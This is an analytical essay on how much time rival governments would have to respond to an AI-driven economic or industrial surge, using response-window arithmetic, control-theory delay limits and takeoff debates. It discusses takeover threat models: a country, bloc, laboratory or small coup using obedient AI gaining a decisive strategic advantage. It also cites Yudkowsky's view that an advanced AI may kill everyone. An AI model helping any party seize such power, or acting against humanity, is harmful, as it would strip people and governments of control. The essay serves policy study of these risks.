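Some delays exist to give people time to object. Micron's New York plant has faced legal challenges and local demands for binding environmental commitments. AI could help everyone prepare their arguments faster, but to avoid the delay, a government would have to give people fewer chances to object. Congress made a similar political choice when it exempted certain CHIPS projects from environmental review. AI could also speed up construction, but this would help the surging country most, because it would have the best AI systems and robots.

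### Ranges for three kinds of response

The ranges below are judgments based on these cases. The last column adds an assumed detection lag of one to twelve months, which would be too short for a government that waited for a surge to show up in GDP.

| Response | Decision lag | Action lag | Decision and action | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared executive action | Days to 3 months | Same day to 3 months | Days to 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
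| New policy | 9 months to 3 years | 3 months to 2 years | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 6 years |
| Building rival industrial capacity | 6 months to 2 years | 6 months to 5 years | 1 to 7 years | 1 to 8 years |

Prepared executive action covers orders that officials have drafted in advance and have the legal power to issue. That range excludes the long effort to close the gap in the American chip controls, which required a new rule. Emergency laws, such as the one passed in September 2001, can take much less time than the range for new policy, though spending the money takes longer. The range for building capacity runs from an ordinary factory built in six to nine months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese pace, to a chip plant that takes five years.

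Earlier detection would help most with the quickest responses. At the long end of the estimates, a twelve-month detection lag makes up two-thirds of the 18-month total for prepared executive action, but only an eighth of the eight-year total for building capacity. If intelligence agencies halved that lag, a government with prepared orders could respond in 12 months instead of 18, but one that had to build chip plants would still need seven and a half years.

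## At what growth rate does the time to respond run out?

The growth rate at which time runs out depends on how long the response takes. Suppose a government notices a surge when three doublings of the surging country's output remain before a response would be useless. A four-year effort to build up its own industry would come too late if that output doubles in less than 16 months. A new policy that takes 18 months would come too late at doubling times under six months, and a prepared order that takes three months would come too late only at doubling times under one month.

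### The response window

A surge of size d, the visible size, needs log₂(D/d) doublings to reach size D, the point of no return at which a given response stops working. If each doubling takes T months, the surge gets from d to D in T × log₂(D/d) months. The response takes effect L months after the surge becomes visible. The response window is the difference:

W = T × log₂(D/d) − L

If W is positive, the response takes effect with that many months to spare. If W is negative, it is that many months late.

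Suppose an automated sector becomes visible when it equals an eighth of the country's original economy, and a response stops working once the sector is as large as that whole economy. The sector has to double three times between those points, which takes 36 months if it doubles every year. A response with a total lag of 18 months would have 18 months to spare, while one with a lag of 48 months would be a year late.

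L starts when the surge reaches d. Adding the time it spent growing unseen would count that time twice, because d already reflects it. In the earlier example of a sector that starts at 0.1% of GDP and doubles every six months, a government that waits for overall growth of 7% gets the figure after 34 months. L includes only the last of those months, between the end of the quarter and publication, plus however long officials take to believe the figure.

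W is positive exactly when 2^(L/T), the factor by which the surge grows during the delay, is smaller than D/d.

Epidemics provide a measured example of growth during a delay. On 13 March 2020, the British government advised people with symptoms to isolate. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases kept doubling about every three days for another nine days, an increase of about eightfold. If hospitals could have coped with only eight times as many cases, the response window would have been zero. Early studies had put the doubling time at five to seven days, which implies growth of only 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold in nine days. A government that relied on those studies would have thought it had much more time than it did. The nine days include the time infections took to show up as confirmed cases, so the advice may have slowed transmission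 before the figures changed.

### Critical doubling times

Setting W to zero gives the critical doubling time, the shortest at which a response still arrives in time:

critical T = L / log₂(D/d)

The table assumes three doublings between d and D. The three lags are also assumptions, chosen to represent a prepared order, a new policy and an industrial build-up.

| Response | Assumed total lag | Critical doubling time | Annual growth at that rate | W if T = 20 months | W if T = 12 months | W if T = 6 months |
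|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared measure | 3 months | 1 month | about 410,000% | 57 months | 33 months | 15 months |
| New policy | 18 months | 6 months | 300% | 42 months | 18 months | 0 |
| Building rival industry | 48 months | 16 months | 68% | 12 months | −12 months | −30 months |

An economy would have to grow far faster than any estimate for the first years after AGI before rivals ran out of time to use a prepared measure. But they could run out of time to build up their own industry at growth rates well within the range of those estimates. If the economy doubled every year, as Binder calculates, the four-year effort to build that industry would finish a year late. If the surging country reinvested only half its output, he calculates a doubling time of 20 months, and the effort would finish with a year to spare. If the country gave up fossil fuels, the effort would finish with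 six months to two years to spare. Whether a rival had time to build up its own industry would therefore depend partly on how much the surging country consumed and how it produced its energy.

The ranges found earlier for government action are wider than these three lags. With three doublings, they give the following thresholds.

| Response | Range of total lag | Critical doubling time | Annual growth at that rate |
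|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared executive action | 1 to 18 months | 10 days to 6 months | 300% at the long end |
| New policy | 1 to 6 years | 4 to 24 months | 700% to 41% |
| Building rival industrial capacity | 1 to 8 years | 4 to 32 months | 700% to 30% |

The assumed 18 months for a new policy is close to the fast end of its range. A response that took five years, as the CHIPS Act did, has a critical doubling time of 20 months, or growth of 52% a year. If output doubled yearly, any response that took more than three years would come too late. The slowest response, an eight-year build-up, runs out of time at growth of about 30% a year, which is also the threshold for explosive growth. That match is a coincidence of the three-doubling assumption, but it means that even the slowest growth economists call explosive would be too fast for the slowest response.

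These ranges assume that detection takes one to twelve months after the surge becomes visible. A government that relied on GDP figures would be handicapped mainly by a large d rather than a long L.

If the window is positive, a response arrives in time, but it may still be too weak. For example, new arms factories would change little if they opened a month before the point of no return with a tenth of the leader's capacity.

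### When the rival grows too

So far, the rival's own economy has stood still. If it also grows, the ratio between the two outputs matters, and T in the formula must be replaced by the time that this ratio takes to double:

relative doubling time = 1 / (1/T − 1/T_rival)

Here d and D are relative to the rival's output when the surge becomes visible. Ordinary growth by the rival makes little difference. If the leader's output doubles every 12 months and the rival's grows at 3% a year, the ratio between them doubles every 12.5 months, which adds less than two months to the window. If the rival's output doubles every three years, the ratio doubles every 18 months, and the four-year effort would finish six months before the window closes rather than a year after. But doubling every three years means growing at 26% a year, which is itself nearly explosive. If the rival grew as fast as the leader,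 the window would never close.

A rival might grow that fast by copying. Forethought considers this the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world, because a leader has to invent what others can imitate. It says, for example, that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, and that this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Forethought also doubts that a leader could stop rivals from taking apart its exported robots and chips. A leader could ban these exports, but it would lose revenue, and its companies would lobby against the ban.

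Copying helps only if the rival can quickly put what it learns into production. If the factories take four years to build, the rival's own growth starts late, and until then the ratio keeps doubling at almost the leader's full speed.

### Where the point of no return might lie

D is the least certain quantity in the formula. Nobody has measured how large a surge must be before a response stops working, and that size differs between responses.

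A low candidate for the lead needed for military dominance is twice the rival's output. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode, raises the possibility that doubling a rival's GDP could bring a 30-year technological advantage, which would be enough. The 30 years match the time countries have recently taken to double their output. The comparison assumes that the extra output would come with better technology, as it did in past growth, but a larger economy might instead produce more of the same goods.

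A higher possible threshold is half of world output. Forethought argues that if growth speeds up with size, a country or trading bloc above that threshold could cut itself off from everyone else and still outgrow them. The country or bloc would have to accept a temporary loss of output, coordinate its companies and block copying. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar shift would raise the US share from about 25% to about 70%. Forethought is unsure whether copying would prevent a leader from reaching 90%.

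The table converts these candidates into doublings for an American surge. It assumes that the automated sector becomes visible when it reaches an eighth of the original American economy and that all other output stays constant.

| Possible point of no return | Sector's size, relative to the original US economy | Doublings after it becomes visible | Critical doubling time, 18-month lag | Critical doubling time, 48-month lag |
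|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the output of a rival that started level | 1 | 3 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Half of world output | 2 | 4 | 4.5 months | 12 months |
| 90% of world output | 26 | 7.7 | 2.3 months | 6.2 months |
| 99% of world output | 296 | 11.2 | 1.6 months | 4.3 months |

If the point of no return comes when the leader produces half of world output, a four-year effort to respond would finish just in time if output doubles every year. If it comes at 90%, there is enough time even if output doubles every six and a half months. But these are thresholds for economic dominance, and a leader might be able to defeat a rival militarily, or protect itself from sabotage, long before it reached 90% of world output.

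An embargo comes too late once the leader no longer needs what the rival sells. No country can make advanced chips alone today. In an illustrative case from Forethought, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. An economy that kept growing at its earlier rate would recover after 1.6 doublings, which takes 19 months if output doubles every year and less than ten if it doubles every six months. The embargo might also slow growth, however. In this example it would only delay the surge, and the country that imposed it would suffer the same initial loss.

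D could also be smaller than d. For example, a laboratory's new model might be able to disable a rival's power grid before the laboratory's activities were large enough for outsiders to notice. In that case log₂(D/d) would be negative, so W would be negative at any growth rate, and a shorter lag would not help unless the rival could also detect the danger sooner.

Forethought does similar arithmetic for a leading company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. The company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to outgrow the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. That takes 8.6 doublings, so its capital would have to double about once a month. Forethought would bet against such speed immediately after AGI, when it expects a doubling time of about a year. It later added that such rapid growth seems more plausible if AI has first improved its own software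 through an intelligence explosion. The starting point matters little at this speed, since beginning with $2 trillion would save the company only one month.

### Earlier notice or a shorter lag

A government can lengthen its window by detecting smaller surges or by responding faster. Each halving of d adds one doubling time to the window, and each month cut from L adds one month. The table shows these effects for a response with an 18-month lag, again assuming that d and D start three doublings apart.

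| Change | W if T = 12 months | W if T = 6 months | W if T = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 months | 0 | −9 months |
| Halve the visible size | 30 months | 6 months | −6 months |
| Cut the visible size to a quarter | 42 months | 12 months | −3 months |
| Halve the lag | 27 months | 9 months | 0 |
| Halve both | 39 months | 15 months | 3 months |

With yearly doubling and an 18-month lag, halving the visible size adds 12 months to the time to respond, and halving the lag adds nine. With a doubling time of six months, halving the lag adds more time than halving the visible size. In general, this is true whenever the doubling time T is less than half the lag L. The two gains are equal at a doubling time of nine months for an 18-month lag and 24 months for a 48-month lag. If more than two doublings separate d from D, a response that is only just in time always gains more from halving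 its lag than from halving the visible size.

Large improvements in visibility can still give a government much more time to respond, because some methods can detect far smaller surges than others. In the earlier example with a six-month doubling time, a government that watched GDP noticed the sector at 4.5% of the original economy. A government that tracked the sector's own sales could have noticed it at 0.4%, about three and a half doublings, or 21 months, sooner.

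The two improvements can also work against each other. Evidence of a smaller surge is usually weaker, so ministers might take longer to accept it or act on it. If the doubling time is six months, a government that can detect a surge at half the size gains six months. If the weaker evidence then led to seven more months of debate, the government would lose a month overall. It would gain only if it had agreed in advance how to respond to weak evidence.

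An error in D affects the window in the same way as an error in d. If the true point of no return is half what a government believes, the window is one doubling time shorter. A fourfold error shortens the window by two years if output doubles every year, but by only two months if it doubles every month. An error in T is more serious for slow responses. A government that believed output was doubling every 12 months, when the true figure was six, would overestimate a three-doubling window by 18 months.

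A simulated epidemic gives some idea of the value of faster measurement. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* compares two ways for a government to adjust its restrictions as an outbreak grows from 100 infected people. Using rapid tests with a two-day delay instead of hospital tests with a 14-day delay cut total cases by 80%, with restrictions that were 6.7% lighter on average. Part of the gain came from reacting more strongly to each change in the case count, which makes a system unstable when the delay is long.

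### A check from control theory

Control engineers have studied this instability in detail, because a controller that uses old measurements can make a machine behave worse than it would with no controller. Their results are an independent check on the response window for a rival that tries to hold back a surge by steady adjustment rather than by one decisive act.

Let y be the amount by which the leader's output exceeds the level its rival would accept. Left alone, y grows at the continuous rate ρ = ln 2 / T. Suppose the rival pushes back in proportion to the excess it can see, which is the excess of L months ago. The excess then changes at the rate

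ρ × y(t) − k × y(t − L)

where k is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, any k greater than ρ would make the excess shrink. With a delay, a weak correction can't keep up with growth, while a strong one overshoots. The rival keeps pushing after the excess has gone, sees its mistake L months later and then relaxes for too long, so the swings can become larger and larger.

The tolerable delay ends where the swings neither grow nor fade. At that borderline y follows a regular wave with frequency ω, and the equation holds only if

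ρ = k × cos(ωL) and ω = k × sin(ωL)

Dividing these gives ρL = ωL / tan(ωL). An angle between zero and 90 degrees, measured in radians, is always smaller than its tangent, so ρL must be less than 1 whatever the strength of the correction. Steady proportional correction can therefore work only if

L < 1/ρ = T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove this limit for the same equation in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*. They also find that the tolerable delay gets shorter as the correction gets stronger. It is close to 1.44 doubling times only when k barely exceeds ρ, and it falls to about 0.87 when k is twice ρ.

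A surge grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 1.44 doubling times, so the limit is equivalent to a response window of 1.44 doublings between d and D, less than half the three assumed so far. In the earlier table, rivals with an 18-month lag could respond in time if the doubling time was six months. Under steady correction, it would need to be at least 12.5 months.

Real controllers also need a margin for error. Åström's (2020) lecture slides, *Feedback Fundamentals*, show that a delay forces a controller to amplify some disturbances at least 2^(L/T)-fold, the same factor by which the surge grows during the delay. His practical rule is to keep ρL below 0.33, which limits the delay to about half a doubling time. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, applied the theory to governments that adjusted restrictions using daily test reports. Allowing for great uncertainty about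 how much each measure would reduce infections, he found that the total delay had to be less than about a quarter of the doubling time. Before full lockdown, cases in the four countries he studied were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days, while the reports alone were 9 to 12 days late. On his analysis, gradual adjustment could not have worked reliably at that rate of spread.

The table gives the shortest doubling time, in months, at which a response with each lag could work.

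| Total lag | One response, three doublings | Steady correction, theoretical limit | Steady correction, Åström's margin | Steady correction, Casella's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 18 months | 6 | 12.5 | 38 | 80 |
| 48 months | 16 | 33 | 101 | 213 |

By Casella's standard, a government with a three-month lag could not reliably use gradual corrections against an economy that doubled every year. With a four-year lag, it could rely on them only if the other economy took almost 18 years or longer to double, growing at about 4% a year or less.

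More sophisticated controllers can tolerate longer delays, but Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove that any linear controller with fixed rules still has a maximum tolerable delay if the system it controls grows on its own. For a single growing quantity, the maximum is 2/ρ, or about 2.9 doubling times. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) defines this kind of limit for a controller that must cope with every delay between zero and the maximum, so the limit matters most when a government doesn't know how long its response will take. Delays that vary around an average are less harmful than a fixed delay. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) finds that a system that is stable with a fixed delay is also stable when its delays are spread around the same average.

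A controller that knows its delay can act on a forecast. Kunisch and Rodrigues base each correction on a prediction of the system's state when the correction takes effect, accounting for earlier corrections that have not yet taken effect. A government could do the same, but its forecast would be sensitive to the growth rate it assumed. If it expected output to double every 12 months and the true doubling time was nine months, it would forecast fourfold growth over two years when actual growth would be 6.3-fold.

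### Why governments are not proportional controllers

The equation describes a rival that pushes a little harder whenever the leader's output rises and eases off when it falls. Governments rarely act like this. They usually take a few large measures at long intervals, and some measures, such as destroying a data centre, cannot be scaled back afterwards. The equation also allows a correction of any size, but a government's strength is limited.

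Casella found that strict lockdowns could suppress an outbreak even when delays were too long for fine adjustment, provided governments imposed them early enough. A measure strong enough to turn growth into decline doesn't need continual adjustment, so the delay determines how early it must start, not whether it can work. The response window therefore describes this case better than the stability limit does.

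An early start has to be earlier than it looks. In Casella's model, the number of active cases peaked at about eight times its level on the day of the Italian lockdown and ten times for the French one. A government that waited until its hospitals were an eighth full would therefore have filled them. The corresponding rule for a surge is that the order must go out before the surge reaches

D / 2^(A/T)

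where A is the action lag. If a measure takes a year to have its effect, the order must go out before the surge reaches half of D when output doubles every year, a quarter of D when it doubles every six months and a sixteenth when it doubles every three months. Ministers would have to act when the surge was still small compared with the danger they feared, which is when the evidence is weakest.

Unlike a virus or a machine, a surging country can also react to what its rival does. It might move its data centres underground, stockpile chips or offer its rival a share of the gains. Casella points out that no theorem extends the limits on linear controllers to every possible policy, and Middleton and Miller note that controllers whose rules change over time can tolerate delays of any length. The 1.44 figure is therefore a warning about one way of responding, not a growth rate above which every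 government is helpless.

### Ceilings, sectors and arsenals

The response window assumes that the surge keeps doubling until it reaches D. If growth stopped first, the response would never become too late. Three doublings look possible with known resources. Demand wouldn't run out either, because Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The higher candidates for D are harder to reach. For the United States to produce 99% of world output while other countries stood still, world output would have to rise 75-fold, and much of the spare land that Erdil and Besiroglu count on is outside the United States.

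T must also describe the same quantity as d and D. Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. For illustration, if production rose from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 20 million in four years, it would double about every five months. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. A rival that feared a robot army would have to set T at five months, while one that feared the leader's total industrial capacity could use a much longer T in the early years. If growth accelerated, later doublings would be faster and the window would be shorter than the current T suggests.

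Output takes time to become military power because a country fights with the weapons it has accumulated, not only with this year's production. Suppose two countries each own weapons worth 20 years of current production, and one starts doubling its arms production every year. After one year it makes twice as many weapons as its rival, but it needs about 3.9 years to own twice as many, even if the rival makes none and neither side scraps any. If its arms production doubled every six months, it would need about 2.4 years.

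This gives a rival that fears being outgunned more time to respond. It can do little for one that fears a cyberattack, since a new model may be usable as soon as a laboratory has trained it. It would also matter less if the new weapons were so much better that the old stockpiles were of little use. That might happen if Forethought is right that a twofold economic lead could bring 30 years of technological advantage.

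## Would slow early growth give enough warning?

The response window so far is based on a constant doubling time. If growth starts slowly and speeds up, the slow doublings could warn a rival before the fast ones arrive. But in the simplest equation for accelerating growth, the time left before output becomes infinite is never longer than the last completed doubling. A rival whose figures are a year old would therefore have no time left when those figures show that output doubled in a year.

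### Christiano's test

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a "slow takeoff", or gradual rise of powerful AI, is one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so in a slow takeoff rivals would see extraordinary growth before the fastest growth began.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this prediction. Christiano argues that developers can build a somewhat worse AI system before they can build an excellent one, and that the worse system would already be very valuable. In his view, if investors would pay a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have profitably spent half as much six months earlier on a less capable one that would still transform it.

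History mostly fits the pattern. Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, and one between 4000 and 3000 BC. The Industrial Revolution fit the pattern. The exceptions are uncertain because estimates of ancient output are sparse, but they are the nearest precedents for a completely new way of producing things.

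Since proposing the test, Christiano may have become less confident that AI will pass it. In a comment on the essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a writer who appears to be Christiano raised their estimate of the chance that AI would fail from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was on scenarios in which AI came close to passing.

The test also measures growth in the whole world's output, whereas a rival has to worry about one country's. Suppose American output, a quarter of the world total, suddenly began to double every year while output elsewhere stayed constant. World output would grow by 25% in the first year, 40% in the second and 57% in the third. It would take about 2.3 years to double and would never quite double within a single year. The world would therefore pass Christiano's test, even though American output had doubled every year from the start.

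### Bostrom's three takeoffs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human-level ability to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* notes that this length affects which responses are feasible. Governments would have time to adapt to a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they could rely only on preparations they had already made. Bostrom warns that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost".

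A moderate takeoff, which Bostrom defines as lasting months or years, could leave a rival with plenty of time or almost none. A government with a prepared order might need only a month or two to respond, while one that had to build chip plants might need eight years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff could also be moderate by Bostrom's definition, since a four-year doubling and a one-year doubling could both happen within a decade.

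Output and capability could also take off at different times. Davidson's earlier work, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, separates how quickly AI's abilities improve from how quickly its effects on the world grow. His best guess was that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year unless people chose to slow down. A rival that feared superintelligence itself could therefore have less than a year to respond after AGI arrived, even if output took several years to double.

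### Binder's path from today's economy

Binder's estimates for the years after AGI suggest what a rival might see if growth began with factories. They come from a 71-sector model in which a planner splits each sector's output between consumption and new capacity. In the model, overall production takes several years to double at first, and electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

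This would give rivals useful warning. If a government accepted the evidence after one year, it would have five more years before electricity generation had quadrupled. If that quadrupling marked the point of no return, a four-year effort to build up its own industry would finish with a year to spare. But the government would have to recognise the surge when generation had grown by less than a fifth. Binder also expects his assumption of no new technology to fail within a few doublings, as AI systems come to outnumber people and transform production.

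### How quickly the doublings could shorten

If robot technology stood still, the robot population would grow at a constant rate. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same resources would produce twice as many and the growth rate would double. In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar therefore looked at how many times production in other industries had to double before costs halved. It took about three doublings for the economy as a whole. Estimates for the energy industries run from two to ten, while computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling. The only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the robot growth rate would probably double after one to five doublings.

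If it doubles after one, growth follows the hyperbolic equation that Forethought uses for whole economies:

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here the growth rate is k × Y, so it doubles whenever output does. Rearranging the equation gives the time left before output becomes infinite:

time left = 1 / (k × Y)

Each doubling of output uses up half the time left, so the time remaining equals the length of the doubling just completed, and the next doubling takes half as long. After a four-year doubling, four years remain.

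If a rival's total lag is L, the time it has left is the length of the last doubling minus L. The table shows the result for lags of one year (year-old figures and an instant response) and four years.

| Last doubling in the record | Time left when it ended | Time left with a one-year lag | Time left with a four-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 8 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 4 years | 4 years | 3 years | None |
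| 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years too late |
| 1 year | 1 year | None | 3 years too late |

If growth data are published a year late and show that the last doubling took one year, a rival has no time left to respond. Even the four-year doubling in Christiano's test would come too late for a rival that needed four years to respond and waited for the doubling to finish.

Real growth would reach some limit before the equation's infinite point, but that would not necessarily give a rival much more time. The next three doublings take up seven-eighths of the time left before that point, so even if growth stopped after them, output would be eight times as large. A limit on the growth rate would help more. If the economy could not double faster than once a year, roughly Binder's figure for present methods, the three doublings after a two-year doubling would take three years instead of 21 months.

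The number of robots the Earth can support would probably not limit growth early on. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as companies have made so far. By their rough calculation, the robot population would be doubling every few days or faster before it got that large. They caution that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold the robots back.

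Slower acceleration leaves more time. If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the last doubling took a year and that the point of no return is three doublings away.

| Doublings needed for the growth rate to double | Length of the next doubling | Time for the next three doublings | Time left with a 12-month lag | Time left with an 18-month lag |
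|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hyperbolic) | 6 months | 10.5 months | 1.5 months too late | 7.5 months too late |
| 3 | 9.5 months | 23 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 10.4 months | 27.5 months | 15.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Growth rate never rises | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months | 18 months |

With a one-year lag, a rival could be six weeks late or have more than 15 months to spare, depending on where in Davidson and Hadshar's range the true figure lies. Nobody has the reliable robot data needed to narrow the range.

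### Output that looks ordinary until late

Steady growth in AI output may barely affect total output until late, as in the earlier example of a small automated sector. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could therefore develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test.

The commenter who appears to be Christiano considers a case where AI output triples every year and adds to what people produce. The table shows this case with human output fixed at 100.

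| Year | AI output at year's end | Growth in total output | Growth shown by year-old figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 11 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 33 | 20% | 7% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 300 | 100% | 50% |

At the end of the fourth year, the economy is about to double within twelve months. A government with year-old figures would see 20% growth, a rate at which output takes almost four years to double. If human output also grew a little, this economy would still pass Christiano's test, because total output would have doubled over the first four years.

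Revenue at leading AI companies is also tripling, according to the White House. The commenter expects people and AI to produce more together than they would separately, which would raise total output earlier and make the takeoff slower. Another participant thinks this effect is small enough to ignore.

### A jump with no slow phase

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano in 2021, expects no early period of slowly accelerating growth. He thinks world output will probably keep growing at about 5% a year until an advanced AI kills everyone. Until then, he expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much.

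Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about whether a slightly worse AI would have only a slightly smaller effect. Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in how fast neutrons multiply determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. Scientists had an almost-working reactor only about an hour before they had a working one. He also points out that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for general usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as possible.

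Yudkowsky's examples show that gradual technical progress can have sudden effects, but not that AI's effects will be sudden. AI companies' fast-growing sales fit Christiano's view better, since customers are already paying for imperfect systems. But those sales are still a tiny share of world output, so they don't show that weaker AI could double the world economy before stronger AI arrived.

Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a less extreme version of the jump, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly more capable within months while physical technology barely changes. AI then takes months, weeks or days to invent technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slower alternative, AI can't improve itself this quickly until machines also automate the physical work behind it, such as making chips. Rivals would therefore see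 physical signs before AI had fully automated science, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years.

Output could also rise before robot production does. Forethought's tenfold gain from AI that directs human workers needs no new factories, and could in principle happen quite quickly if workers and regulators adapted. A rival waiting for robot production to rise might therefore miss an important surge in output.

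There is a historical precedent for losing a contest before growth speeds up. By 1700, well before industrialisation accelerated world growth, European powers ruled much of the Americas and held ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant argued that the point of no return had already passed by then. Conquest over two centuries is a loose comparison for AI, but it suggests that power can shift before output does.

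### A visible warning that officials don't believe

The same participant imagines that American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer would first accept that a faster kind of growth might have begun only at the end of the seven-year doubling. Under the hyperbolic equation, about seven years would then be left, compared with about 15 if the observer had recognised the change at the end of the first doubling.

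Every extra doubling that officials wait for as confirmation uses up half the time left. If a government that had seen a four-year doubling waited for a two-year doubling as well, it would have two years left instead of four. If it also waited for a one-year doubling, it would have one year left.

Officials may also accept the evidence but still do little. Yudkowsky gives the example of Covid, when governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that people and institutions don't speed up when technology does. American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. A month is about 2% of a four-year doubling time and a third of a three-month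 one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the past century happening ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

### Telling a surge from an investment boom

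The first signs on Binder's path would also appear in an ordinary boom. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction work, machine tools would run short, and idle factories would reopen. Physical goods would cost more at first. Factories might also employ more people while the boom lasted, so a rival waiting for mass layoffs would miss the early stage.

Fast growth in one product is weak evidence of an industrial explosion. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at some point without causing one. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, so a much shorter doubling time across many types of robot would be stronger evidence.

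The signs in the table are inferences from how Binder and Forethought expect a surge to work, and nobody has tested them.

| What to watch | Ordinary boom | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at new factories | Grows with production | Stays small as production grows |
| Where new robots go | Mostly to existing businesses | Increasingly to making robots, machine tools and power plants |
| Doubling times | Lengthen as customers' needs are met or workers run short | Shorten in several industries at once |
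| Share of output invested | Falls back when the boom ends | Keeps rising |

Staffing is probably the best early sign, because a surge depends on factories that can expand without more workers. A rival could look for plants that use a lot of power and ship many goods but have few cars parked outside. One such plant might be a demonstration project, but dozens of them making parts for each other would be hard to explain as an ordinary boom. Doubling times would take longer to interpret, since a rival has to see two doublings finish before it can compare them. On Binder's path, two doublings of electricity would take six years.

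If AI research sped up first, none of these signs would appear in time. A rival would need evidence from inside the laboratories, such as the share of research that AI systems were doing without human help.

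## What would a rival with little time do?

A rival with little time to respond can copy the leader, bargain with it, or try to stop it by sabotage or war. Copying works only if the delay is short compared with the leader's doubling time. Bargaining gets harder as growth speeds up, because the leader cannot commit to promises it will soon be strong enough to break. Sabotage and war become more tempting as time runs out, but remain extremely dangerous between nuclear-armed states.

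### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner take over the world. Forethought asks whether a country could gain one by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Under hyperbolic growth, a larger economy grows faster, so an early lead widens. In an illustrative case where two countries follow the same hyperbolic equation and one starts twice as large as the other, the larger country is three times as large as the smaller one after doubling its output once, five times as large after doubling it twice, and nine times as large after doubling it three times.

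Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade grow together as one bloc. If the United States kept its quarter of world output, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore sets its threshold at half of world output. The United States and its allies together already exceed that threshold, so as a bloc they could try to outgrow the rest of the world sooner than a single country could.

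Members of such a bloc might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the other 25. Forethought doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent its regions from breaking away.

Forethought finds the objection that rivals could copy the leader "fairly convincing". Copying is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century. AI might spread the same way, because its owners would need other countries' factories and workers. If an American AI system taught workers in German factories to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany and would help build the next generation there. If several American companies competed to sell this service, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

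Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it blocked copying, but it is unsure whether any government would make the effort. It thinks the most likely case is an allied bloc extending today's chip export controls. Another possibility is a small group seizing power in a coup and using obedient AI systems to run the government. A rival could therefore treat a sudden ban on selling AI services abroad as a warning, since a government that only wanted to get richer would have little reason to impose one.

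### How quickly followers copy AI

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated a lag of about three months for open models, which anyone can download. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, puts China about six months behind. These figures compare released models, so a rival could be further behind a leader's unreleased systems.

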